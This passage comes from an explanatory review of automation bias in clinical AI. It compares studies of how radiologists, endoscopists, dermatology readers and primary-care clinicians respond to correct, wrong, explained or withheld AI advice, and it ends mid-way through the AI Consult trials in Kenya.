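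Both recall rates are far above the UCLA and Malmö figures. Reweighting corrects the proportion of cancers, but it doesn't change the decisions readers made when more than a third of the women had cancer. The difference between 208 and 168 is therefore more useful than either number alone. Sossavi and colleagues attribute it to the AI's lower specificity, which was 71.5% on its own, against an average of 84.5% for the radiologists who read first.

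### The Nottingham eye-tracking study

The clearest recent evidence on false alarms comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a University of Nottingham study that recorded the same readers' decisions and eye movements with and without AI. The ten readers came from the National Health Service's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial program made by Lunit. The program marked every region that it scored at 10 or more for suspicion, on a scale of 0 to 100.

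The team chose mammograms on which the program would often be wrong. It correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. Among the healthy women, it raised false alarms on 14 and left 6 unmarked. The reference standard was biopsy results or three years of follow-up. The table gives medians across the ten readers for the mammograms on which the program was wrong. A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one point.

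| Measure | Unaided | Aided | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, 14 healthy women with false AI alarms | 21% | 39% | .004 |
| Sensitivity, 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% | .002 |
| Fixations per second, cancers the AI missed | 0.47 | 0.44 | .03 |
| Seconds per fixation, healthy women with false AI alarms | 0.56 | 0.54 | <.01 |

The program raised a false alarm on all 14 healthy women in the first row, yet the readers made fewer false positives with it than without it. Going by the medians, a typical reader wrongly recalled 11 of the 14 women unaided and 8 or 9 with the AI. The tool could induce new false positives only among the 3 women this reader had cleared unaided, so at least 5 or 6 of the remaining false positives were errors the reader had already made without it. This is approximate because medians don't follow individual readers, but most of these errors did not begin with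 the tool.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of the 14, a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when they read it unaided. Only two did so with the AI, which had marked three regions and scored them 35, 35 and 10.

The low scores may explain why readers became less suspicious. The analysis treats any mark as a false alarm, but a radiologist already worried about a spot could reasonably take a score of 35 out of 100 as reassurance. The study did not test this, but could have done so by showing some readers the marks without the scores.

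The order of the sessions is another possible explanation. Every reader worked unaided first, and readers were less likely to suspect cancer in the second session, both where the AI had raised a false alarm and where it had missed a tumour. A general drop in suspicion on a second look would have lowered sensitivity and raised specificity. The drop was larger where the AI had missed a cancer (32 percentage points) than where it had raised a false alarm (18 points), which suggests that the missing marks also had an effect.

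The eye movements also suggest that the AI was the cause. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib notes that the readers' gaze changed only on mammograms where the AI was wrong. If familiarity with the images explained the change, their gaze should have changed on the others too. Taib interprets the lower fixation rate as reduced search effort where the AI had failed to mark the cancer.

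However, the changes in gaze were small. Over a 30-second reading, the difference between 0.47 and 0.44 fixations per second is about one fixation. That alone seems unlikely to make a typical reader miss four or five more cancers out of 14. Readers may have looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them because they were not marked, and this cannot be detected by counting fixations.

Median reading time rose with the number of marks, from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, counting both correct and false marks. Mammograms with many marks may also be harder to read, so the AI may not account for all of the extra nine seconds.

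Because readers may dismiss false alarms, Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers give priority to reducing missed cancers, without adding more marks. The advice is sensible, but the study only partly supports the idea that readers can dismiss false alarms. A typical reader still recalled about 60% of the healthy women the AI had marked. The test set was also unlike a clinic, since the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, and the six healthy women it correctly left unmarked provided little comparison for the false alarms. The team also acknowledges that it tested one manufacturer's software and that the readers had little experience with it.

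### Do the AI and radiologists raise the same false alarms?

In Nottingham, the readers and the AI mostly marked the same healthy women as suspicious, so the AI could add few new false positives. There was much less overlap in the UCLA study. Researchers ran an AI program, Transpara, on 3,183 tomosynthesis examinations from 2,977 women, which radiologists had already read in ordinary practice between 2013 and 2017. False alarms occurred in 541 examinations: 233 from the AI only, 237 from the radiologist only and 71 from both.

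The AI raised false alarms on 304 examinations and the radiologists on 308. If these false alarms were unrelated, about 29 examinations would have had both by chance. The actual figure was 71, which shows that some women's images look suspicious to both. But the radiologists had already cleared the other 233 examinations on which the AI raised a false alarm (77%), and the AI could have induced an error on any of them. If the radiologists had accepted every alarm from the AI, examinations with a false positive would have risen from 308 to 541, an increase of 76%.

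The two studies' results differ partly because the researchers chose cases differently. The Nottingham team picked mammograms for a demanding test, while the UCLA radiologists were seeing ordinary patients, few of whom had cancer. The UCLA overlap is probably closer to what a clinic would find, although the researchers acknowledge that they did not use consecutive cases and studied only one centre, one mammography manufacturer and one AI tool.

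The AI and the radiologists also tended to be wrong about different women.

| | AI only | Radiologist only |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with a false alarm | 233 | 237 |
| Findings marked | 932 | 315 |
| Most common type of finding | Harmless calcifications (40%) | Masses (47%) |
| Second most common type | Asymmetries (13%) | Asymmetries (19%) |
| Average age | 60 | 52 |
| Dense breasts | 24% | 57% |
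| Earlier breast surgery | 37% | 11% |
| Earlier breast imaging | 95% | 78% |

The harmless calcifications the AI marked included calcium in the skin and artery walls, which radiologists often recognise at a glance. Another 12% of its marks were on harmless changes left by surgery. Shahrvini, the study's lead author, said developers should let the software use earlier examinations to check whether a finding has stayed the same. Since 95% of the women with AI-only false alarms had earlier images, many of these alarms might be avoidable.

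The difference in breast density is harder to interpret. Dense tissue can hide or imitate a lump, and the UCLA researchers suggest that the AI may be better at telling overlapping tissue from a suspicious finding. But the women with AI-only false alarms were on average eight years older, and breasts usually become less dense with age. With another program, ProFound AI, false positives were instead more likely in women with extremely dense breasts, as well as in older women and Black women, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood*. A hospital therefore can't assume that one program's pattern will apply to another.

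Race may matter for Transpara too. Black women made up 14% of the women with AI false positives and 8% of those with radiologists' false positives in an earlier conference report of the UCLA study, Diagnostic Imaging's *Mammography Study Compares False Positives Between AI and Radiologists in DBT Screening*. These percentages don't give an individual woman's risk of a false positive.

### Which false alarms clinicians accept

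An AI's false alarm harms a patient only if a clinician acts on it. In the Strasbourg study, second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcifications (29 of 46), 46% on small ones (81 of 177) and only 21% on harmless masses (9 of 42). Masses also caused the most false alarms among radiologists at UCLA, so clinicians seem most likely to accept an AI's mistake when they might have made it themselves.

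The Strasbourg figures can't show how many of the accepted alarms were the AI's fault. The second readers always saw the first reader's marks when they judged a case, so a radiologist who accepted a false mark on a harmless mass might have recalled the woman even without it.

It is easier to tell whether the tool caused a false positive when the AI's opinion comes after the human decision. One part of *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* used AI as an extra check in a working screening programme, and the software flagged 1,345 cases for another human review. The reviewers recalled 55 of the women, so the tool's flags led to 11 additional cancer diagnoses and 44 false positives. This means 20% of these recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, close to the 21.9% for the centre's ordinary recalls.

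The reviewers dismissed the other 1,290 alarms, more than half of the total, after looking at earlier mammograms. This supports Shahrvini's point about earlier images. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, so the false alarms added a modest amount of work.

### Earlier experiments with deliberate false alarms

*The message matters* notes that in earlier studies of detection software, wrong marks often increased the number of false positives. A chest X-ray experiment in Rhode Island, which ran from September 2020 to January 2022, tested this with simulated AI results. Radiologists judged the same 90 X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The researchers made the AI wrong on 12 cases, with 8 false alarms and 4 missed cancers, and correctly told the radiologists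 that its area under the ROC curve was above 0.85.

In some sessions, the radiologists thought the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in one they thought the researchers would delete it. In the last session, the AI also drew a box around the suspicious area. One of the six radiologists realized the cover story was false, so the analysis includes only the other five.

| | False positives on the 8 false alarms | Cancers missed among the 4 the AI missed |
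|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept, no box | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

False alarms clearly misled these radiologists, unlike the Nottingham readers. But the radiologists also wrongly asked for a scan in about half of the readings without AI, so the AI can't account for all of the 86%. On average, the simulated AI added 29 to 35 percentage points to the rate of wrong requests.

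Radiologists made more false positives when they believed the result would stay on file than when they believed it would be deleted (p = .03). The researchers suggest that disagreeing with the AI feels riskier when there is a record of it. This is plausible, and some radiologists in Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey had the same worry. But with five radiologists judging eight cases, each session had only 40 readings, so the 5.5-point difference is about two readings. The radiologists also faced no real legal risk, so the experiment may have understated the effect. The evidence that false alarms mislead people is much stronger than the evidence that keeping a record makes this worse.

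The Rhode Island results may differ from Nottingham's because of how the AI presented its advice. In Rhode Island, the result was only "Abnormal" or "Normal", and the experimenter also read it aloud. The Nottingham program gave scores, so readers could tell a weak alarm from a strong one. The Rhode Island AI was also right on 87% of cases, compared with 53% for the Nottingham program, and readers may have sensed which was more reliable.

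In the Munich study of brain aneurysms described earlier, false alarms made readers less certain without raising the overall number of false positives (average specificity was 79% with and without AI). *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* collected 90 ratings of harmless spots that the AI had marked, such as loops in a vessel. Readers were sure that there was no aneurysm in 56 of these ratings without AI but in only 40 with it, and most of the change came from inexperienced readers. Readers recommended a follow-up MRI scan for these spots 36 times with AI and 24 times without it, although the overall change in recommendations could be due to chance (p = .21). Counting only wrong diagnoses would miss this effect, because a patient can have an unnecessary scan even when the radiologist doubts that there is anything to find.

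### False alarms during a moving examination

In a colonoscopy, alarms appear while the doctor moves a camera through the bowel looking for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. False alarms are hard to count in this setting. Van Berkel, Opie and colleagues (2022), in *Initial Responses to False Positives in AI-Supported Continuous Interactions*, describe a randomised trial that reported 48 false alarms from software used in 508 colonoscopies. The trial counted only areas that the software had traced continuously and the doctor had judged not to be a polyp. Many false alarms appear only briefly, so counting all of them would have produced a higher total.

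Van Berkel and colleagues studied how 21 endoscopists responded to such alarms. They used a videogame controller to move forwards and backwards through 14 ten-second clips from real colonoscopies. In each clip, a circle imitating an AI alarm surrounded either a polyp (six clips) or something harmless (eight clips). The harmless features were bubbles, mucus, folds in the bowel wall and small pouches called diverticula, with two clips of each. Participants pressed one of two buttons to indicate whether they saw a polyp.

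Participants slowed down abruptly within half a second of the tool's circle appearing, whether or not it was a false alarm, but stayed slow for longer when it marked a real polyp. Correct decisions took 19.4 seconds on average and wrong ones 27.1 seconds. Decisions took longest for clips showing mucus and shortest for those showing diverticula. Some participants took more than a minute to dismiss a false alarm. Van Berkel and colleagues therefore argue that a tool's overall false-positive rate is not enough to predict how much it will disrupt an examination, and that developers should first remove the types of false alarm that cause the most delay and error.

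The study had no condition without the circle, so it can't show that the alarm itself caused the delay. An endoscopist might slow down for a patch of mucus anyway. Participants said they would have inspected the area more closely in 88% of the viewings that showed a fold, but in the laboratory they couldn't wash or inflate the bowel, which might have quickly shown them whether the alarm was false.

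The participants did not find false alarms much of a hindrance. They rated the AI as more helpful when it marked a polyp, but their ratings of how much it got in the way changed less between clips. One thought areas the software wrongly marked were still worth washing and inspecting. Another, a nurse endoscopist, worried about the time needed to be sure the machine was wrong. A consultant warned that too many false alarms would make endoscopists stop using the system. Each participant saw only eight false alarms in one short session, too few to find out when that would happen.

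## Does the effect depend on who uses the tool and when its advice appears?

A tool's average effect can hide large differences between users and between ways of presenting the same advice. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 34 looked at the clinician's expertise and 19 at whether the AI explained its advice. Only one compared giving advice before the clinician's own decision with giving it after.

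### Experience

An analysis of 140 radiologists, published in 2024, did not find that AI helped beginners most. The radiologists judged chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, both with and without AI. For each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung, they gave a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how far each probability was from the reference standard.

Depending on the radiologist, the AI increased average error by up to 1.3 points or reduced it by up to 1.4 points, while unaided errors averaged between 6 and 14 points. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI tools before did not predict who would benefit.

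Unaided skill did not predict benefit from the tool either. The team measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another to avoid an error caused by regression to the mean. For example, a radiologist who usually gets 80% of cases right might score 70% in an unlucky session. The next score will probably be close to 80% with or without a tool, and a researcher could mistake the recovery for the tool's benefit. When the team used the same cases for both measurements, they found a strong but false link between poor unaided performance and benefit.

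The effect depended on the size of the AI's errors. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference standard, radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, their errors grew by 16.8 points. Overestimates of disease tended to do more harm than underestimates of the same size.

Many other studies do report larger gains for less experienced readers. The review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* found the largest gains among trainees and non-specialists. In the Singapore mammography study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, senior residents' sensitivity rose from 55.4% to 64.1% and consultants' from 68.5% to 70.5%. Overall accuracy rose by 4.3 points for the senior residents and 1.6 for the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance.

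Much of the evidence on reader experience is weakened by small groups. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found several studies in which less experienced readers benefited more, but many of the experience groups contained a single reader. For lung nodules, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* reports that sensitivity rose by 17.4 points for juniors and 11 for seniors. The senior figure comes from one study, and the reviewers warn against concluding that juniors benefit more. In the liver study by Yoon and colleagues, the software did little to change the differences between junior and senior radiologists. Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which experts and non-experts gained about equally, six in which non-experts gained more and two in which experts gained more.

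Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tools. Suppose every case has a yes-or-no answer, the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the reader's, and the reader adopts the AI's answer in a fixed share of disagreements. The change in the reader's accuracy is then

share adopted × (AI's accuracy − reader's unaided accuracy)

The table applies this to two hypothetical clinicians. The junior is right 70% of the time and adopts the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements. The senior is right 85% of the time and adopts the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements.

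| AI's accuracy | Change for the junior | Change for the senior |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +12 points | +1.5 points |
| 80% | +6 points | −1.5 points |
| 60% | −6 points | −7.5 points |

The junior gains eight times as much as the senior from an excellent tool, but the senior loses more from a poor one, despite following it half as often, because the senior has more correct answers to lose. A study of one tool therefore can't show whether juniors benefit more from AI in general.

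Junior clinicians seem more willing than senior ones to change their answers. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, a study of brain MRI reports, junior radiologists changed 30.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's suggestions, and senior radiologists changed 21.2%. Most changes in both groups were correct, so this willingness helped when the model was good.

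In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions lowered radiologists' accuracy at every level of experience, but less so for the most experienced. All three groups chose the right category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists chose correctly for 45.5% of mammograms, and the review gives 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 19.8% for inexperienced ones. The three juniors in the AICare study were less accurate with the tool, but they are too few to add much evidence.

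In two of the studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, clinicians who began with a negative view of AI agreed with it less often. No study in the review tested whether such attitudes affected accuracy. Sceptics could be more or less accurate than enthusiasts, depending on the tool.

### Judging first or seeing the advice first

In concurrent use, also called a one-step workflow, clinicians see the AI's advice from the start. In second-reader use, or a two-step workflow, they give their own answer before seeing the advice. Many researchers favour the two-step workflow because they expect clinicians to anchor on advice they see early. But clinicians can also anchor on their own first answer and ignore good advice that comes later.

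Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared two workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 findings on X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start (one-step), and eight saw it after making a provisional judgment (two-step). The AI gave a confidence score for each finding and red-flagged those scoring 60% or more. Radiologists reported flagged findings 71% of the time in the one-step workflow and 65% in the two-step workflow (p = .07).

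The AI and the radiologists may agree simply because both can detect the abnormality. To isolate the influence of the flag, Fogliato and colleagues compared findings just below and just above the 60% threshold, which should be similar except that only those above it were flagged. In the one-step workflow, radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. In the two-step workflow, they reported 25% and 40%.

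The radiologists in the two-step workflow changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, so the flags can't explain much of their 15-point rise. Most of the rise probably reflects real differences between the findings. The extra 13 points in the one-step workflow are therefore a better estimate of the effect of an immediate flag.

This influence hardly changed overall accuracy, which was 91% in the one-step workflow and 90% in the two-step workflow. On the findings radiologists most often agree about, the one-step group did slightly better when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

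Radiologists who saw the advice from the start rated it useful on 36% of images, compared with 17% for those who saw it after making their own judgments (p = .11). They also rated the AI higher for speeding up their work, at 4.2 out of 7 compared with 2.5 (p = .05). Yet the two groups spent almost the same average time per image, 189 and 191 seconds. The low ratings for advice shown later may be a poor measure of its value. A radiologist who has already found an abnormality doesn't need a flag pointing to it, and one who has just finished 33 decisions may resent having to reopen them.

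Physicians were more willing to revise their answers in a trial of written cases mentioned earlier. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. The model analysed the case, then compared its analysis with the physician's and commented on where they disagreed. Of 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and 43 answered first. Each worked through up to six cases in an hour.

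| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Each score is the percentage of 19 possible points that graders awarded for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. It is not the percentage of patients diagnosed correctly. The paper's summary gives 90% for the AI alone, probably because it uses the median instead of the mean.

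Both workflows beat conventional resources by a statistically significant margin, but the trial had no separate group that used only conventional resources. The 75% baseline is the score for the first answers of physicians in the second-opinion group, so their gain of about seven points includes any improvement they would have made by taking a second look without the AI.

The three-point difference between the workflows could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = .026). Everett and colleagues randomised whole sessions of up to five people, so chance differences between the groups are more likely than if they had randomised the 70 participants individually.

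Having physicians answer first caused an unexpected problem, because they pasted their answers into the system along with the case. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each workflow. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The model was told to ignore the physician's answers but evidently did not always do so. Developers could avoid this problem by having the model finish its own list before it receives the physician's.

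The physicians in Goh and colleagues' earlier trial worked on the same cases with an ordinary chatbot and did not significantly improve. Everett and colleagues credit the custom design for the difference, since the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but more physicians in the earlier trial were using generative AI for the first time (32%, compared with 8% in the later one).

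Judging mammograms before seeing the AI's advice gave radiologists little protection from its errors in a study led by Filippo Pesapane and published in European Radiology in 2026. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the study. Six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read 200 mammograms. Without telling them, the team shifted 30% of the AI's suspicion categories by one step. When the advice came first, the radiologists followed the altered category in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it came second, they abandoned a correct judgment for the altered category in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

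The two percentages measure over-reliance in the two senses described earlier, and only the second is limited to right answers that readers gave up. If the radiologists' first judgments were right about 86% of the time, as they were on the unaltered cases, the radiologists gave up roughly 39% of their right answers. Some of these changes probably reflect inconsistency, because radiologists often waver between neighbouring categories. The least experienced pair had the highest rates in both workflows (41.7% and 38.3%), and the most experienced pair had the lowest (30.0% and 28.3%).

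These radiologists revised their assessments far more readily than the veterinary radiologists. They had one category to reconsider per patient instead of 33 findings, and a one-step change is easy to accept. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who changed a mammogram's category cited two reasons about equally often: the AI had shown them something they had missed, and they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

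### When the tool explains its advice

Developers often add explanations to help clinicians tell good advice from bad. In terms of the formula above, a useful explanation makes clinicians adopt right answers more often without making them adopt wrong ones more often, while a merely persuasive explanation makes them adopt both more often.

Pesapane's team tested heat maps, which colour the parts of the mammogram that most influenced the AI. When the AI's advice came first, the radiologists followed wrong advice in 17.8% of readings with heat maps and 36.1% without them. When the advice came second, the figures were 17.2% and 33.9%. Even the most experienced pair made a biased decision in about one in six of the altered cases.

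However, the heat maps always came last. By then the radiologists had read the same mammograms unaided and with plain AI advice, at least a month apart, so they may have grown warier of the tool. The altered advice may also have made the maps look more useful than they would be in practice. The team changed the category that the AI displayed, but if the map still reflected the AI's original analysis, it would not always have matched the new category. A map is more likely to fit a mistake that the AI makes itself.

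*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined an AI's own mistakes on skin images. Nature Medicine published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one experiment, 623 lay people decided whether a mole was a melanoma. In another, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for a range of skin diseases. Participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence score, either alone or with a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images.

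The table shows how much lay people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they saw each kind of advice.

| | Prediction only | Heat map | Similar images | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |

Written explanations were the most persuasive, whether the AI was right or wrong. They still gave the largest average gain (7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone), because the AI was right on ten of every 12 images. Assuming the effects in the table stayed the same, the AI would have to be wrong on more than about 42% of images for written explanations to do worse on average than the prediction alone. A better average doesn't help the people harmed by a wrong answer, though.

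Physicians gained 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 from written explanations. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .27). DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two figures for the published version. Written explanations did help physicians judge their own answers, raising the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy to .49, from .08 without AI.

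Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that expertise protects against it. But the physicians also had very little accuracy to lose, since without AI their first choice was correct for only 11.5% of images. The AI was wrong on about 2.5 of each physician's 12 images, or about 380 readings in all, so bad advice could have changed perhaps 44 right answers to wrong ones. The lay people, who were right about 70% of the time, could lose much more. Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This is better evidence for the role of expertise than the comparison with lay people, whose task was different.

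The same problem affects the study's measure of deference. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were wrong on every image that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each of these images right would get two of them wrong 78% of the time. The definition also picks out people who are bad at those images, which may partly explain why deferential participants had lower unaided accuracy.

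With that caveat, seeing the AI's advice first seemed to increase deference. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share who deferred was 19 percentage points higher when the AI went first. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy in either experiment.

Several differences could explain why heat maps halved the errors in Milan while explanations made some errors worse in the skin study. Breast radiologists can use years of experience to check a highlighted area, but a lay person has little basis for judging a claim that a mole has an irregular border. Written explanations also interpret the image for the reader, which heat maps don't. The language model in the skin study had to justify the AI's prediction even when it was wrong, and many of its justifications relied on features that were only partly visible.

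Written explanations can help specialists, though. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned radiologists to work without a language model or with one of three formats of its output, and collected 2,020 assessments. Accuracy was 7.2% higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the model's standard output (p = .040) and 9.7% higher than with a list of possible diagnoses (p = .004). They suggest that visible reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 2.8 points compared with plain AI.

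Results were also mixed in Jackson and colleagues' review, where explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made wrong advice more harmful.

### When the tool withholds its advice

If wrong advice does harm, a developer could program the AI to give no advice when its prediction is uncertain. Researchers call this selective prediction and have usually evaluated it by simulation, assuming that clinicians who get no advice on a case decide as they would without the tool.

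Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians, mostly hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The cases were patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. The AI rated how likely each cause was, and the clinicians decided which to treat.

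Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every AI prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it, including three on which the AI was likely to mislead. The table covers only the predictions that the system would withhold. A false positive here means treating a condition the patient does not have, and a false negative means failing to treat one the patient does have.

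| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False-negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the advice recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, and it reduced only needless treatments. In 100 decisions where the patient needs the treatment and 100 where the patient doesn't, clinicians without AI would treat 40 patients needlessly and miss 31 who need it. Wrong advice would raise these figures to 55 and 41. Withholding it would bring needless treatments back to 41 but leave 42 patients without treatment they need. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

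All the clinicians had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may still have taken it to mean that the condition was absent, much as readers may treat an unmarked mammogram as clear. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the causes the AI did rate came to mind more easily, so clinicians gave less thought to the others.

Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, plus a few correct ones to make the system less perfect. Software in a hospital would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would probably show some wrong advice and withhold more correct advice. The study also had every clinician work without AI first, so fatigue may account for part of the drop in accuracy. The team did not test the five-point difference between showing and withholding wrong advice,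 because it compared each condition only with unaided work.

Familiarity with decision-support tools may reduce the harm from withheld advice. Jabbour and colleagues found that withheld advice raised the false-negative rate by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. They did not design the study to compare these groups, however. The experienced users were also more likely to be older and to be physicians, so the smaller effect may be due more to their training than to their experience with the tools.

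## Do the results of controlled studies hold in working clinics?

Software for reading mammograms has disappointed in practice before. In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection, an older technology that marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. American centres later used it for almost three-quarters of screening mammograms, according to NEJM Clinician.

The reader studies had been somewhat promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists judged mammograms from 120 women. Thirty-one of the women had cancers that were found only after radiologists had called a screening mammogram normal. The software raised sensitivity from 32.2% to 42.1%, but it also raised the share of healthy women recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%. In a clinic where five women in 1,000 have cancer, the same changes would mean about 140 extra false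 alarms for each extra cancer found.

In practice, false alarms increased but cancer detection did not improve. NEJM Clinician summarises an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, 25 of which used the software. At the centres that adopted it, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9% and specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, while sensitivity did not change.

A later study of more than 625,000 digital mammograms found that no measure of accuracy was better with the software (Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening*, 2015). The study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), also looked at radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without the software. Their odds of catching a cancer were 0.53 times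 as high with it (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a radiologist who finds 85% of cancers unaided would find 75% with the software.

Nobody randomised these mammograms, so the women whose images were read with the software may have differed from the others. Radiologists may also have come to search less carefully where the software marked nothing. A reader study lasting a few sessions would probably not detect this habit.

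### AI Consult: fewer errors in the notes

AI Consult allows a closer comparison because researchers evaluated it twice at the same chain of clinics, using different measures of success. The chain, Penda Health, runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree.

The tool works inside the electronic patient record. Each time a clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the language model GPT-4o checks the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can still keep their decision.

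Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool's introduction at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose about half of the clinicians at each clinic to receive it. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

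After a one-month introductory period, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and treatment errors were 13% less common, or one fewer for every 14. These figures imply that the raters found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and a treatment error in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

The raters saw only what the clinicians had written. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it, because AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps. A clinician who listened to a child's chest and wrote it down would probably get a better rating than one who did the same and wrote nothing. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement was in the care rather than the record.

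Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). This matters less for the comparison between groups, because random mistakes by raters who don't know which group a visit belongs to tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

All 36 users who answered a survey said that AI Consult had improved the quality of their care, and 75% called the effect substantial, but another 21 users did not answer. In calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. This difference was not statistically significant (p = .23), and only about 39% of patients responded. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

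### AI Consult: the randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reported a trial with patients' health as the main outcome. The Gates Foundation funded the work, and OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to use the same record system with or without AI Consult.

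The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, of whom 9,347 were in the main analysis. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Family physicians who did not know which group each patient was in then decided which patients had experienced treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

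Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The table compares the trial with the earlier study. The figure before each slash is the result with the tool.

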